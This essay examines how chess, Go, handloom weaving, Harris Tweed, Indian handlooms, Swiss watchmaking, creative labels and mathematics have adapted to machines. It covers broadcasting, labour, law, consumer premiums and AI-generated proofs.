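Prize money at the top has not kept up with the growth in audience. The world title match had a prize fund of $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, which was only about a third as much after inflation. Averre describes chess as commercially underdeveloped and reports that FIDE's new president, the Kazakh billionaire Timur Turlov, wants to turn it into a multi-billion-dollar business. Some of the new money goes to events outside FIDE. Anicker notes that Chess.com runs events with prize funds comparable to those of FIDE's most important tournaments.

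### The evaluation bar

A slow game of chess can take five to seven hours, and for most of that time two people sit still. A novice can't tell who is winning. Broadcasters now put a bar beside the board, part white and part black, which moves with an engine's judgement of the position. Engines express that judgement in pawns, so +3 means that White's advantage is worth about three extra pawns. The website Lichess converts it into White's percentage chance of winning with this formula, where c is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn:

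W = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c))

White's share of the evaluation bar is 59% with a one-pawn advantage, 75% with three pawns and 95% with eight. Losing a pawn in a level position moves the bar by nine percentage points, while losing one when eight pawns ahead moves it by only about two. Viewers therefore see a big swing only when a mistake matters. They often see it before the player notices the mistake, which gives them something to watch for.

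Anicker traced the bar's arrival through 271 hours of commentary from 11 world championships and Candidates tournaments. At the 2013 title match, the commentators used no engine. They told viewers they wanted to give the human view, because showing the best move made a broadcast entirely about whether the players would find it. But anyone at home with an engine could see when the commentators, strong players themselves, had misjudged a position.

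The 2014 match introduced a compromise that became standard, in which the broadcast shows the bar but usually hides the engine's recommended moves. Commentators therefore know who is better but have to work out why. Anicker concludes that people and machines now produce the commentary together. Commentators start from the bar and take back an opinion as soon as the bar moves against it. Broadcasters also began to report players' accuracy as measured by an engine, which Anicker sees as the clearest sign that authority over standards has passed to the machine.

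His counts are weaker evidence than the passages he quotes. He treats the phrases "practically speaking" and "from a human point of view" as signs of deference, but commentators used them only 29 times, or about once every nine hours. The counts don't show how often a commentator stood by an opinion that the bar contradicted. A broadcaster could measure that by hiding the bar from the commentators in half the games and asking them, at fixed moments, who was ahead and how sure they were.

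The evaluation bar, which shows an engine's estimate of each side's chances, probably helped chess keep its new viewers. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Why Go is Going Nowhere* (2026) attributes the success of televised chess in Norway to Magnus Carlsen and to the arrow that shows Stockfish's evaluation. But the bar had been standard for six years before the chess boom, and Go has not had a similar boom even though its broadcasts also show an engine's estimate.

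Chess broadcasters have kept adding technology to their coverage. For the current title match in Geneva, FIDE's official broadcast has a move predictor, estimates of winning chances and graphics showing how the players use their time, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). The broadcast still employs three well-known human commentators to explain these features.

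### People watch people

Chess engines have their own championships, which stream around the clock to very small audiences. The Top Chess Engine Championship usually has hundreds of live viewers, or perhaps a few thousand for a final. The 2023 human title match peaked at 572,000 viewers. An engine final that drew 5,000 people at once would have less than a hundredth of that audience, although its games are far better. The comparison is slightly unfair because engine events last for weeks and have almost no publicity, but publicity alone could hardly close a gap that large.

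A machine can draw a crowd when it plays against a person, as AlphaGo did in 2016. Ten years later, Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo still had sponsors. 정 reports that they were the *Korea Economic Daily* and the publisher of a well-known series of maths workbooks.

Spectators may also care about a particular player. Carlsen, the best-known player in the world, played in the 2021 title match but had given up the title by 2023, yet the peak audience fell by only 7%. His absence may have reduced the audience by more than that, since online chess had grown in the meantime and the 2023 match was much closer.

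### Did one star save shogi?

In Japan, people often credit shogi's popularity to Sota Fujii. He turned professional in October 2016, won his first 29 games and in 2023 became the first person to hold all eight major titles. Go is a natural comparison because Japan's falling birth rate affects both games, and engines surpassed the best players of both at almost the same time. In June 2025, a reform committee at Nihon Ki-in published figures for both games from a government survey of people who had played, in person or online.

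| Survey year | Go players | Change | Shogi players | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2.05 million | | 4.42 million | |
| 2011 | 1.53 million | −25% | 3.93 million | −11% |
| 2016 | 1.40 million | −8% | 3.63 million | −8% |
| 2021 | 1.05 million | −25% | 3.37 million | −7% |

Shogi lost players at almost the same rate in Fujii's first five years as in the five years before. He may have prevented a steeper fall, since Go lost a quarter of its players over the same period. But Go had also lost a quarter between 2006 and 2011, when no program could beat a professional without a large handicap, so its later decline could have had causes other than AI. The 2021 figures are also hard to interpret because the pandemic closed the clubs where many older people played.

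The survey doesn't count people who only watch shogi. There are enough of them that Japanese fans have a word for them, *miru-shō*, and Fujii's influence on them was probably much greater. Engines also added to his fame. In June 2020 he played a quiet defensive move in a title match, and it caused a sensation in the press because a leading engine ranked it first only after examining about 600 million positions.

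Go declined despite having stars of its own. Yuta Iyama became the first person to hold all seven major Japanese Go titles in 2016, just as the steep second fall began. South Korea has had Shin, the world's best player. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo's Go, the Lingering Echo Amidst Swirling Pollen*, South Korean players were winning international titles in 2024 while the Go community was upset that the government had budgeted zero won for Go. A star seems to bring viewers and publicity, but a game also needs somewhere for newcomers to go next.

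### Why Japanese Go is short of money

Nihon Ki-in has lost money in most of the past 30 years, so its losses began about two decades before AlphaGo. In the 2023 financial year it took in 2.74 billion yen and spent about 2.89 billion. It paid 52.5% of its income to active and retired players, up from 29.1% in 1985, while the number of people it paid rose from 308 to 426. That comes to about 3.4 million yen each, or very roughly $22,000. Cutting these payments by a tenth would have closed the deficit.

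Tournaments provide about 60% of the association's income. That income has hardly fallen, although the committee says tournaments have become less profitable each year. The greater danger is dependence on newspapers, whose circulation in Japan has roughly halved since 2000. The association's plan for 2025, *2025年度事業計画* (2025), lists newspapers or groups of newspapers as the sponsors of all seven major titles. The *Mainichi* newspaper has already shortened the match for its title, the Honinbo, from seven games to five. Women's events have found sponsors in other industries, including hospital groups, a logistics company and, for a league launched in 2025, a railway company and a credit-card company. A federation can measure its own risk by calculating the share of its income that comes from its largest sponsor's industry.

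The committee also criticised the association for marketing mainly to people who already played well. Chess platforms grew by marketing mainly to beginners and weaker players. Sales at the association's Go centre in Yurakucho, central Tokyo, had recovered to only about 70% of their pre-pandemic level, and the centre will close in February 2027. In its notice, Nihon Ki-in attributes the closure only to "various circumstances". According to Slashdot's summary of an article in *The Economist*, the association has looked into selling its Tokyo headquarters, and young people in the region are moving to chess, shogi and video games.

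### Korean Go after AlphaGo

At first, the 2016 match brought new pupils to Korean Go. *AI battle sparks Go wave in Korea* quotes a teacher in Seoul who was getting many more calls and visits, especially from preschool girls. Another surge came in 2023, when the heroine of the Netflix drama *The Glory* used Go in her revenge. Universities asked for lectures and the Korea Baduk Association sent professionals, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Song Hye-kyo Interested After Watching Big Go Game*. Go had its own hit series, but beginners take longer to understand a full-sized Go board than a chess position, and no Go platform came close to Chess.com's reach.

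Large companies kept funding professional Go after AlphaGo. KB Kookmin Bank continued to sponsor the top Korean team league, and the Nihon Ki-in's plan for 2025 still lists international events backed by LG, Samsung's insurance company and the noodle maker Nongshim. Disputes within the game may threaten this money more than engines do. In January 2025 the Chinese champion Ke Jie withdrew from a title match in Seoul after receiving penalties for putting captured stones in the wrong place, under a rule introduced during the tournament. China's association then barred foreign players from its domestic competitions, which cost many Korean professionals a source of income.

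Most children at Korean Go academies, which are private after-school classes, have no plans to become professionals. Cho (2025), in *From Go to jump rope*, found at least 55 registered academies in Seoul with "Go" in their names. Parents want their children to learn to concentrate, and working parents need somewhere for them to spend the afternoon. Go engines don't reduce the value of either. But skating, taekwondo or jump-rope classes can provide both, and pupils usually leave when schoolwork gets harder. One boy who had played for four years told Cho he was about to switch to maths lessons.

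A count from a single year can't show whether academies are closing, but spending figures give some idea of why if they are. Korean families spent 11% more on non-academic classes in 2024 than in 2022, even though the number of pupils fell, and inflation accounts for about half of that rise. Since the total market grew, an academy that lost pupils in those years probably lost them to other classes as well as to the birth rate.

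### The closure at Myongji University

Myongji University, south of Seoul, opened its Department of Baduk (Go) Studies in 1997. The department admitted 20 Korean students a year and trained teachers, journalists and researchers. In 2022 the university decided to close it during a merger with a college. *Korea's only university department teaching 'Go' faces closure* (Ko, 2022) reports that the university cited a 2016 Gallup survey in which the share of adults who enjoyed Go had dropped from 26% to 23%, and only 9% of people aged 20 to 35 were interested.

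Nam Chi-hyung, the head of the department, objected that Gallup had done the survey before the AlphaGo match. If so, Lee's defeat could not have caused the fall it recorded. Nam also argued that the same figures implied a growing market, because most Go players are old and South Korea will have many more old people. That is a fair argument for teaching pensioners, but a weaker one for expecting enough young students to enrol in a degree course.

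Myongji University's Go department offered to add chess and bridge and become a mind-sports department, according to *Opinion Poll*, an appeal its supporters posted on a Go forum. The university refused and suggested a non-degree course for elderly students, which the department turned down. In July 2024 a court rejected a request by 69 students, teachers and applicants to stop the closure, and the department admitted no new students from 2025. The judges accepted that the university was short of money and said keeping the department would take places from other subjects, as Lee Tae-hee writes in *Closure of Myongji University's Go department will proceed, Seoul High Court says*.

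The other departments on the 2022 list were maths, physics, chemistry and philosophy. The university planned new courses in subjects such as K-pop and beauty design. AI had not surpassed people in any of those four subjects by 2022, so the list reflects what applicants wanted. Student numbers had also fallen nationally by 18% in a decade, according to The Korea Times (2024), and universities in Seoul merged or closed 330 humanities and social science departments between 2022 and 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Assemblywoman Kang Kyungsook of the National Innovation Party* (2025). AI may have made a Go degree seem less worthwhile, but the closure can be explained without it.

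### Who gained and who lost

Streamers gained the most. Anicker describes a new kind of chess career for people who are not especially strong players but can turn an engine's analysis into a good story. The best-known chess channel on YouTube, GothamChess, belongs to an international master, one rank below grandmaster. Some elite players now also depend more on their videos than on prize money.

Commentators have more work and less authority. Explaining an engine's recommendations still takes skill, but it is closer to interpreting than to judging.

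Mid-ranked professionals gain little from streaming, because viewers can all watch the same few people. If 100 players streamed and each one's audience were inversely proportional to their popularity rank, so that the tenth got a tenth as many viewers as the first, the top ten would have 56% of all viewers and the bottom 50 would share 13%. These proportions are invented, but online audiences often follow a similar curve. Nihon Ki-in spreads its income much more evenly and gives players pensions, which has protected mid-ranked players. Its committee now says the pensions are unsustainable, so those players may lose income even though engines didn't cause the deficit.

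Teachers of young children have kept their market better than teachers of advanced players. The professional who heads the academy Cho visited has run it since 2018, two years after AlphaGo. The closure at Myongji will mostly affect other countries, since about 30 of its graduates had gone abroad to teach. Some suppliers are also seeking buyers abroad. *Artisan behind Korea's legendary baduk boards* (Park, 2026) profiles a maker with 70% of the Korean market for Go boards, whose sons are expanding exports as demand shifts online.

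### Being paid to make mistakes

Anicker argues that audiences value human players for fighting, suffering and making mistakes after hours of brilliant play. Broadcasters have built on this with heart-rate monitors and a "confessional booth", where players leave the board to tell viewers what they think of their position. This is a good deal for players who want a contest, because they get an audience and an income that lets them train full-time, so they can still achieve something difficult.

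Depending on viewers is worse for players who wanted to play as well as possible. Mistakes make good viewing, so organisers who need an audience have a reason to shorten games so that players make more of them. When the novelist Jang Kang-myoung asked Go professionals what "human Go" would mean now, they mentioned errors, facial expressions and the stories around a game, according to Librairie Coréenne. None of these has much to do with excellence. Jang asks what would become of classical music if a great record label praised an amateur orchestra with moving life stories above the Berlin Philharmonic. The comparison goes too far for chess and Go at present, because the largest prizes still go to the winners. It fits streaming better, where a weaker player with a better story can earn more than a grandmaster.

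A federation could find out how far its players have accepted this bargain by holding a slow event and a fast one in the same month, with equal prize funds, and seeing which one they enter. If most players choose the slow event and most viewers watch the fast one, the federation can use some of the income from the fast event to pay for the slow one.

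## Protecting human-made work by law and label

Someone who buys cloth or a novel usually sees only the finished product, whereas chess spectators can watch a player think. If a machine can make something similar for less, people who make it by hand need buyers who will pay extra for human work, or a law or contract that stops other producers from using machines. British handloom weavers had neither such buyers nor such protection.

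### The collapse of handloom weaving

Machines made the weavers prosperous at first. Spinning mills produced cheap yarn from the 1780s, and weavers were needed to turn it into cloth. In the trade's best years, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Acemoglu and Johnson trace what happened next in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), using estimates that the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910.

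| Year | Handloom weavers in cotton | Average weekly pay (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | No figure |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8.25 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 6.25 |
| 1839 | 135,000 | No figure |
| 1850 | 40,000 | No figure |
| 1862 | 3,000 | No figure |

Weavers' pay fell by more than two-thirds while their number rose and then held steady. Anyone counting only the weavers would have seen no sign of trouble until after 1831. In 1814, a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, had about 47 shillings a week left after paying for its looms and rent. By 1833 it had less than eight. Some of these figures come from inquiries that Parliament held because weavers had petitioned for help. Witnesses therefore had a reason to exaggerate, but people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline.

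The power loom cannot fully explain the fall in handloom pay, which had already dropped by 59% by 1820, when Britain had about 14,000 power looms. Early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms, though by the mid-1820s they were up to seven and a half times as fast. If each did the work of three handlooms in 1820, which is only a guess, machines wove about 15% of the cloth. Weaving was also cheap to take up and easy to learn, and 56,000 more people had entered the trade since 1806, so weavers were competing with one another before most of them had to compete with machines.

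By 1820 cotton factory workers earned about a quarter more than handloom weavers. Some historians think weavers stayed at home because they valued their independence. At home they chose their own hours and worked beside their families, which they could not have done in a factory. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other jobs. Cotton factories added only 36,000 jobs between 1806 and 1820, fewer than the number of people who became handloom weavers in those years.

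Parliament refused weavers' requests for a minimum wage in 1808 and again in the 1830s. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, and the law restricted unions. A label would hardly have helped the weavers, because people who bought plain cotton wanted it cheap and had no reason to care who wove it.

### Harris Tweed and the protected name

People in the Outer Hebrides, a chain of islands off north-west Scotland, still weave by hand for a living. The *Harris Tweed Act 1993* reserves the name Harris Tweed for cloth that islanders have woven by hand in their own homes. The wool must be new, and mills on the islands must dye and spin it and finish the cloth. Anyone may weave a similar tweed by machine and sell it under another name.

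The Act protects one stage of manual work in a largely mechanical process. Mills spin the yarn on machines, and weavers have replaced their old looms with wider ones that produce more cloth for the same effort. The law allows better tools as long as a person powers the loom. A guild that writes its own definition must also choose which stage people have to do, and it can pick the one buyers care about most.

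Islanders had to defend the Harris Tweed name long before they had the Act. In 1909 they registered a trade mark, an orb with a cross on top. In the 1950s a mainland company, the Argyll-shire Weavers, began selling its own "Harris Tweed" with a shield on the label. The company went to court for the right to do so and lost in 1964, after what was then the longest case in Scottish legal history, according to the Harris Tweed Authority's *Spotlight on history* (2026).

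The Authority, a public body that the Act created, now checks the cloth in three steps:

1. The mill submits the finished cloth with a signed declaration that everyone involved followed the Act.
2. An independent inspector examines it.
3. If it passes, the inspector irons the orb onto the cloth.

Mills pay for this through a charge for using the mark. The Authority's turnover in 2024 was £0.6 million, or about £1 for each metre of cloth. Anyone who works in the industry can also ask a court to stop a seller of false Harris Tweed, so a weaver does not have to wait for the Authority to act. Scottish Legal News' *Harris Tweed Authority awarded damages and permanent interdict against retail chain* reports that a court awarded the Authority £25,000 against a chain of shops that had put the name and the orb on its shopfronts, and permanently banned the practice. Counterfeit cloth is no longer the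 main problem. *The Courts*, published by the mill Harris Tweed Hebrides, is more critical of goods that carry the orb but contain little or no Harris Tweed.

The law has protected the name much better than it has protected jobs. The Harris Tweed Authority's *Socio-Economic Impact Assessment of the Harris Tweed® Industry* (2026), written by the consultancy BiGGAR Economics, puts output at 7 million metres in 1966 and under 200,000 in 2009. The Act was in force during the worst of this decline. A businessman bought the main mill in 2006 and cut its range from several thousand patterns to four. Local investors reopened another mill and won customers back, and output reached about 1.5 million metres in 2017, but by 2024 it had fallen to about 573,000. According to UKFT, the trade body for British fashion and textiles, output fell further in 2024/25, although one mill kept growing.

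In 2024 the industry's 160 weavers earned an average of about £19,350 after expenses, compared with a median income of £40,058 on the islands. Some weave for only a few months a year, but even the best-paid weaver in the survey made only £35,000. Nearly three-quarters are over fifty, and fewer than 2% are under thirty. Gulf Today's *Tweed's youthful makeover resurrects symbol of Scottish heritage* (2025) reports that the Authority began recruiting in 2023 and offered workshops for beginners after a wave of retirements.

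Weavers' pay is low partly because of who gets the money from the label. Most weavers are self-employed and work to order for the mills, which deal with the customers. Going by the survey figures, a weaver receives roughly £6 a metre. If we assume the cloth sells for £50 a metre in a shop, the mills could double weavers' pay by adding 12% to that price. The legal definition covers where and how people weave but not what they earn. A new guild could include a minimum rate in the terms for using its mark.

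### India's reserved textiles

India's parliament passed a law in March 1985 that binds producers by reserving certain textiles for handlooms. It took effect a year later, according to India Code's *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (1985). An advisory committee recommends which textiles to reserve, considering how much employment this would create, and officials may seize reserved goods that they believe were made on a powerloom, according to People's Archive of Rural India's *The Handlooms (Reservation Of Articles For Production) Act, 1985*.

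The government first reserved 22 kinds of articles and later halved the list. Apparel Resources' *Tamil Nadu notifies powerloom owners for abstains from producing handloom items* lists the 11 that remain, which include saris, towels, bedsheets, shawls and lungis (cloths men wrap around the waist). Most are everyday goods, so the law can protect far more weavers than a luxury label can. But if it works, it also makes poor families pay more for ordinary cloth.

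Enforcement is difficult because inspectors have to visit workshops, and India has more than two million powerlooms. In one Tamil Nadu district, which has had an enforcement office since 1998, an official warned powerloom owners of fines between 10,000 and 25,000 rupees per loom and up to three months in prison, Apparel Resources reports. An owner who made an extra 50 rupees a day by weaving reserved towels would gain 15,000 rupees over 300 working days. Even the maximum fine would deter that owner only if the yearly chance of being fined were above 60%. Seizure and prison add to the risk, but an owner who expects an inspection once in ten years will probably take it.

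Government censuses counted about 6.6 million handloom weavers and allied workers in 1995–96, 4.3 million in 2009–10 and 3.5 million in 2019–20. They lost jobs far more slowly than the British weavers did after 1831. The counts don't isolate the law's effect, since handloom weavers also received subsidies and government orders. Most of those who kept the occupation stayed poor. In the last census, about two-thirds of weaver households said they earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, then about $70.

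### A new reason to buy a mechanical watch

Swiss watchmakers recovered from Japanese competition without reserving anything for handwork. In 1945 they had more than 80% of the world market, according to Works in Progress' *Watch men*. Cheap Japanese watches, first mechanical and then quartz, took most of it. Employment in the Swiss industry fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985, according to the historian Donzé's study of the Swatch Group.

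In *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, Raffaelli (2013) used archives and interviews to study how mechanical watches came back. The Swiss share of world watch exports by value dropped from 55% to about 30% in a decade, and was back at 55% by 2008. Makers had sold the watch as a precision instrument, which no longer made sense once a cheap quartz watch kept better time. They then sold it as a fashion accessory and finally as a luxury. Raffaelli attributes the recovery to new claims about what a watch and a watchmaker were, leaders who promoted those claims, and advertising that connected the product with the past and used the language of art and craft.

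Swiss makers in effect got buyers to compare watches by tradition instead of accuracy. Quartz watches are more accurate than mechanical ones, but they don't have two centuries of tradition behind them. A community that sells objects can choose to compete on something other than performance in this way, but correspondence chess players can't as long as they score their games by who wins.

Machines contributed to the recovery too. The Swatch, a cheap plastic quartz watch launched in 1983, gave Swiss factories work and income when few people wanted mechanical watches. Jean-Claude Biver, a leading advocate of traditional watchmaking, said in the late 1990s that quartz watches had saved the Swiss industry. Most mechanical watches also contain many machine-cut parts. Swiss law requires at least 60% of a "Swiss made" watch's production cost to be incurred in Switzerland, but it does not require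 handwork. Buyers are paying for an older technology and Swiss origin, and only partly for human labour.

*Technology Reemergence* (Raffaelli, 2019) builds a general theory from the Swiss watch industry alone, which Raffaelli could study only because it recovered. Many trades have presumably told equally good stories about tradition and disappeared anyway. Growing wealth in Asia also brought Swiss makers new customers, regardless of how they advertised. By 2024 the industry employed about 65,000 people, nearly three-quarters as many as in 1970. Few of the people who lost their jobs can have benefited from the recovery, because a watchmaker who was 45 in 1975 had reached retirement age by the time mechanical watches were booming.

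### Human-made marks in writing and music

An inspector can visit a weaver's house and see the loom, but a novel or a song leaves no such evidence of how it was made. People in the arts have therefore had to find other ways to check that a person made the work.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. A person must have written the text, although the author may use AI for minor tasks such as checking spelling and grammar. Authors declare that their book qualifies, sign a licence and receive a mark that readers can look up in a public database. The Guild takes authors at their word. If it discovers that someone lied, its main remedies are to withdraw the licence or sue for misuse of the trade mark.

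In January 2026, Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. It asks users to report suspicious recordings and may remove music on suspicion alone. This is quicker than proving that a recording breaks the rule, but an innocent musician could lose sales because a listener's suspicion was wrong. It is also unclear whether "substantial part" covers a song whose words and melody were written by a person but whose instruments were all produced by AI.

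Programs that claim to detect AI writing or music can help organisers choose which works to examine, but they wrongly flag some honest people, as the statistical tests for cheating do in chess. Drafts and recording sessions are better evidence. A novelist with two years of dated drafts can show how a chapter changed, and an organiser can ask about the changes. Someone could fake the drafts with AI, but would then have to explain them in person.

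Rules against AI use can hurt people who did their own work if the rules come late or are too broad. In November 2025 the Ockham New Zealand Book Awards disqualified books by Stephanie Johnson and Elizabeth Smither because their publisher had used AI images on the covers, although both women had written their books without AI. The organisers had added the rule in August, when the covers were already finished. A rule that covered only the text, or that started with the next year's books, would have avoided this.

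The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association had the opposite problem the following month. Its new rules for the Nebula Awards would have let authors who had used a language model compete if they disclosed it. Members objected at once. The board apologised and excluded any work that a language model had written even in part. The association could have learned its members' views before announcing the rules by showing them a draft.

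### Film awards and union contracts

In April 2025 the American film academy, which awards the Oscars, decided that using AI tools would "neither help nor harm" a film's chances of a nomination. Voters were to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. The decision followed a dispute over *The Brutalist*, whose editor had revealed that software adjusted the actors' Hungarian pronunciation. Its star, Adrien Brody, still won best actor. The rule left each voter to decide how much AI help was too much. That is workable for a prize, but it would be useless as a label because buyers could not know what it guaranteed.

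Hollywood's unions won protections against AI in their contracts with the studios. Under the agreement that ended the Writers Guild of America's 2023 strike, AI could not count as a writer. Studios could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell them if any material the studios supplied came from it. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent before making a digital copy of the actor. Studios also had to notify the union and bargain with it if they wanted to use a wholly artificial performer.

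These terms protect ordinary writers and actors as well as stars, and they apply even if audiences can't tell human work from AI work. Employees also see what happens inside a production, so they can report a breach that viewers wouldn't notice. But the contract binds only companies that have signed it. In September 2025 a small company presented an AI-generated "actress", Tilly Norwood, and said that agents were interested in representing her. SAG-AFTRA replied that Norwood was not an actor, and warned studios that had signed its contract about their obligations. It could not enforce those obligations on people who make films outside the studios. An agreement between handloom weavers and half of the mill owners would have had the same limit.

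### Do people pay more for human work?

Experiments mostly support people's claim that they value human work. In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Christoph Fuchs, Martin Schreier and Stijn van Osselaer ran four studies that varied whether participants believed a product was handmade or machine-made. Participants found the product more attractive when they believed it was handmade, largely because they felt it contained love. They favoured handmade gifts for people they loved but not for distant acquaintances, and paid more for handmade gifts when they wanted to express love than when they wanted the product that worked best. A potter who sells wedding presents can therefore expect a handmade label to help more than one who supplies canteens can.

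The effect is smaller and less certain for writing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments in which more than 27,000 participants rated creative writing, but only some were told that AI had been involved. Disclosing AI's involvement lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%. The drop persisted across different types of writing and different descriptions of the AI.

Readers who rate a story lower because AI wrote it may still pay as much to read it. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson gave about 650 Americans the first half of a story written by GPT-4. They told half of the readers the truth and told the rest that a named human author had written it. Readers who knew about the AI judged the story less authentic and more predictable. To read the ending, readers in both groups had to give up part of their $3.50 payment or spend time copying out text, and both groups offered about the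 same. Afterwards, almost 40% of those who thought the author was human said they would have paid less for a story by AI. The stakes were small, and people who are halfway through a story may just want to know how it ends. Even so, publishers should not set prices from surveys of what readers say they would pay.

Buyers usually can't check the label themselves. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to tell poems by well-known poets from AI imitations, and the participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Other participants rated the AI poems higher on average, but rated a poem lower when they believed it came from AI. In a November 2025 survey of 9,000 people by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% failed to identify which of three songs were AI-generated. About 12% would have got all three right by tossing a coin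 for each song, so many listeners must have relied on misleading clues.

This makes false labels tempting, because a cheat can collect the premium without doing the work. False labels also reduce what honest makers can charge. If readers would pay £2 extra for a book they knew a person had written, but think one in four labelled books is false, they should pay only £1.50 extra for a labelled book. Each exposed cheat lowers that figure for everyone who uses the label. The Velvet Sundown had passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in July 2025 before the people behind the band admitted to using AI. The case probably made listeners more suspicious of other unknown bands.

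A maker can measure the premium instead of relying on experiments on other products. An online shop can show the label to a random half of its visitors, keep the price the same and compare sales. If 10% of visitors normally buy, the shop needs about 3,800 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. It can then raise the price of labelled items and see how many buyers it loses.

### When handwork takes five times as long

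Suppose a factory sells a blanket for £50. The price covers £20 of materials, £15 for one hour of labour and £15 for everything else. A weaver needs five hours to make the same blanket, and has the same other costs. At £15 an hour, the weaver has to charge:

£20 + (5 × £15) + £15 = £110

That is a premium of 120%. In general, if handwork takes n times as long and labour makes up a share s of the factory's price, the premium must be (n − 1) × s, which here is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

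If buyers will pay only 20% more, the blanket sells for £60. After £35 of other costs, the weaver has £25 for five hours of work, or £5 an hour. The product survives and may even sell well, but the weaver earns a third of the factory wage.

The number of buyers who remain depends on how widely their willingness to pay varies. To illustrate how quickly a market can shrink, the table uses two invented assumptions, that the average buyer would pay 20% extra for handwork and that the number of buyers who would accept a premium p falls as e^(−p/0.2).

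| Share of the factory price that is labour people would do by hand | Premium needed | Buyers who would pay it |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12% | 55% |
| 10% | 40% | 14% |
| 30% | 120% | 0.25% |
| 60% | 240% | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |

The first row shows why it helps to require handwork at only one stage, as the law does for Harris Tweed. If machine weaving accounts for 3% of a cloth's price, weaving it by hand at a fifth of the speed adds only 12%. Spinning the yarn by hand as well might raise the premium above what almost anyone would pay.

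Books and recordings are different because the maker does the work once and sells many copies. A novelist who needs £30,000 for a year's writing has to earn £10 a copy from 3,000 readers, but only £1 a copy from 30,000. An established author can therefore nearly match the price of an AI-written novel, while an unknown one has to charge a premium that few strangers will pay. Publishers who want new human authors may have to support their first books from the sales of successful ones.

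### Who gets left out

Critics of labels say that they save a few makers for rich customers and abandon everyone else. The three cases partly support them.

| Protection | Who bears the extra cost | Workers at the latest count | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris Tweed's legal definition | Buyers who choose it | 160 weavers | Orders and pay |
| India's reserved articles | Anyone who buys them, and powerloom workers who lose business | 3.5 million, including allied workers | Pay, and sales lost to illegal powerlooms |
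| Swiss watches as a luxury | Mostly well-off buyers | About 65,000 in the whole industry | People who made ordinary watches |

The criticism applies best to Harris Tweed, since 160 people are far too few to absorb the workers of any large trade. But they live in small communities with few other employers, and the wider industry supports about 370 jobs on the islands. A label may be worthwhile there, even though it would have done nothing for the 240,000 handloom weavers in Britain's cotton industry. The criticism applies less well to the Swiss watch industry, where luxury watches brought back tens of thousands of jobs, although these came a generation late and went mostly to people who had not lost the earlier ones.

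India's law keeps handweaving from becoming a luxury niche, but families who pay more for a handwoven towel are in effect paying a tax to support weavers, and poor families spend a larger share of their income on such things. The weavers still earn little, because the law limits competition from powerlooms but not from other handloom weavers. Low pay also drove much of the British decline. A government that mainly wants to protect weavers' incomes could pay them directly from general taxes and let people buy cheap cloth. But it would have to persuade taxpayers to fund this every year, and weavers who are proud of selling what they make might not want to live on a grant.

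Lawmakers and guilds can tell early whether their protection is helping makers by publishing three figures each year: the number of makers under 35, the median pay per hour, and the share of the final price that goes to the maker. Sales and brand awareness can rise while all three fall. If a trade has 50 makers on a decent income and 5,000 people who want to join, its label helps the craft but cannot be the main plan for the 5,000.

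## Reorganising research and programming communities

Other people use much of what mathematicians, programmers and forecasters produce, so these communities have less protection than chess or luxury watchmaking when machines overtake them. But their members also enjoy the work, learn from it and compete at it, as chess players do. In 2026 many of these communities had to decide which of these purposes they could still defend.

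### Proofs in abundance

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that they contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of these previously unsolved problems.

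Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, describes a four-page announcement and a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Reading the proof at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Nobody needs to read it to confirm that it is correct, because the computer has checked it, but the check doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true.

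Taipei Times (2026) reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao calls this a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance". Many mathematicians expect to be needed for the next step, turning proofs into understanding, as handloom weavers were needed when yarn first became cheap. It matters a great deal how soon machines can do that work too.

At present, people have plenty of work to do in understanding and explaining machine proofs. The mathematician Sarah Hart writes in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026) that much of the October release seemed to be correct but was "appallingly written". Its most admired result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems so hard that even finding a roughly good answer is out of reach. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist in Texas, studied the proof in a human-machine team made up of an OpenAI model and several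 colleagues, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. Moshkovitz then explained the proof in whiteboard talks, which Aaronson, a colleague in Texas, advertised on his blog.

### What mathematicians say their work is for

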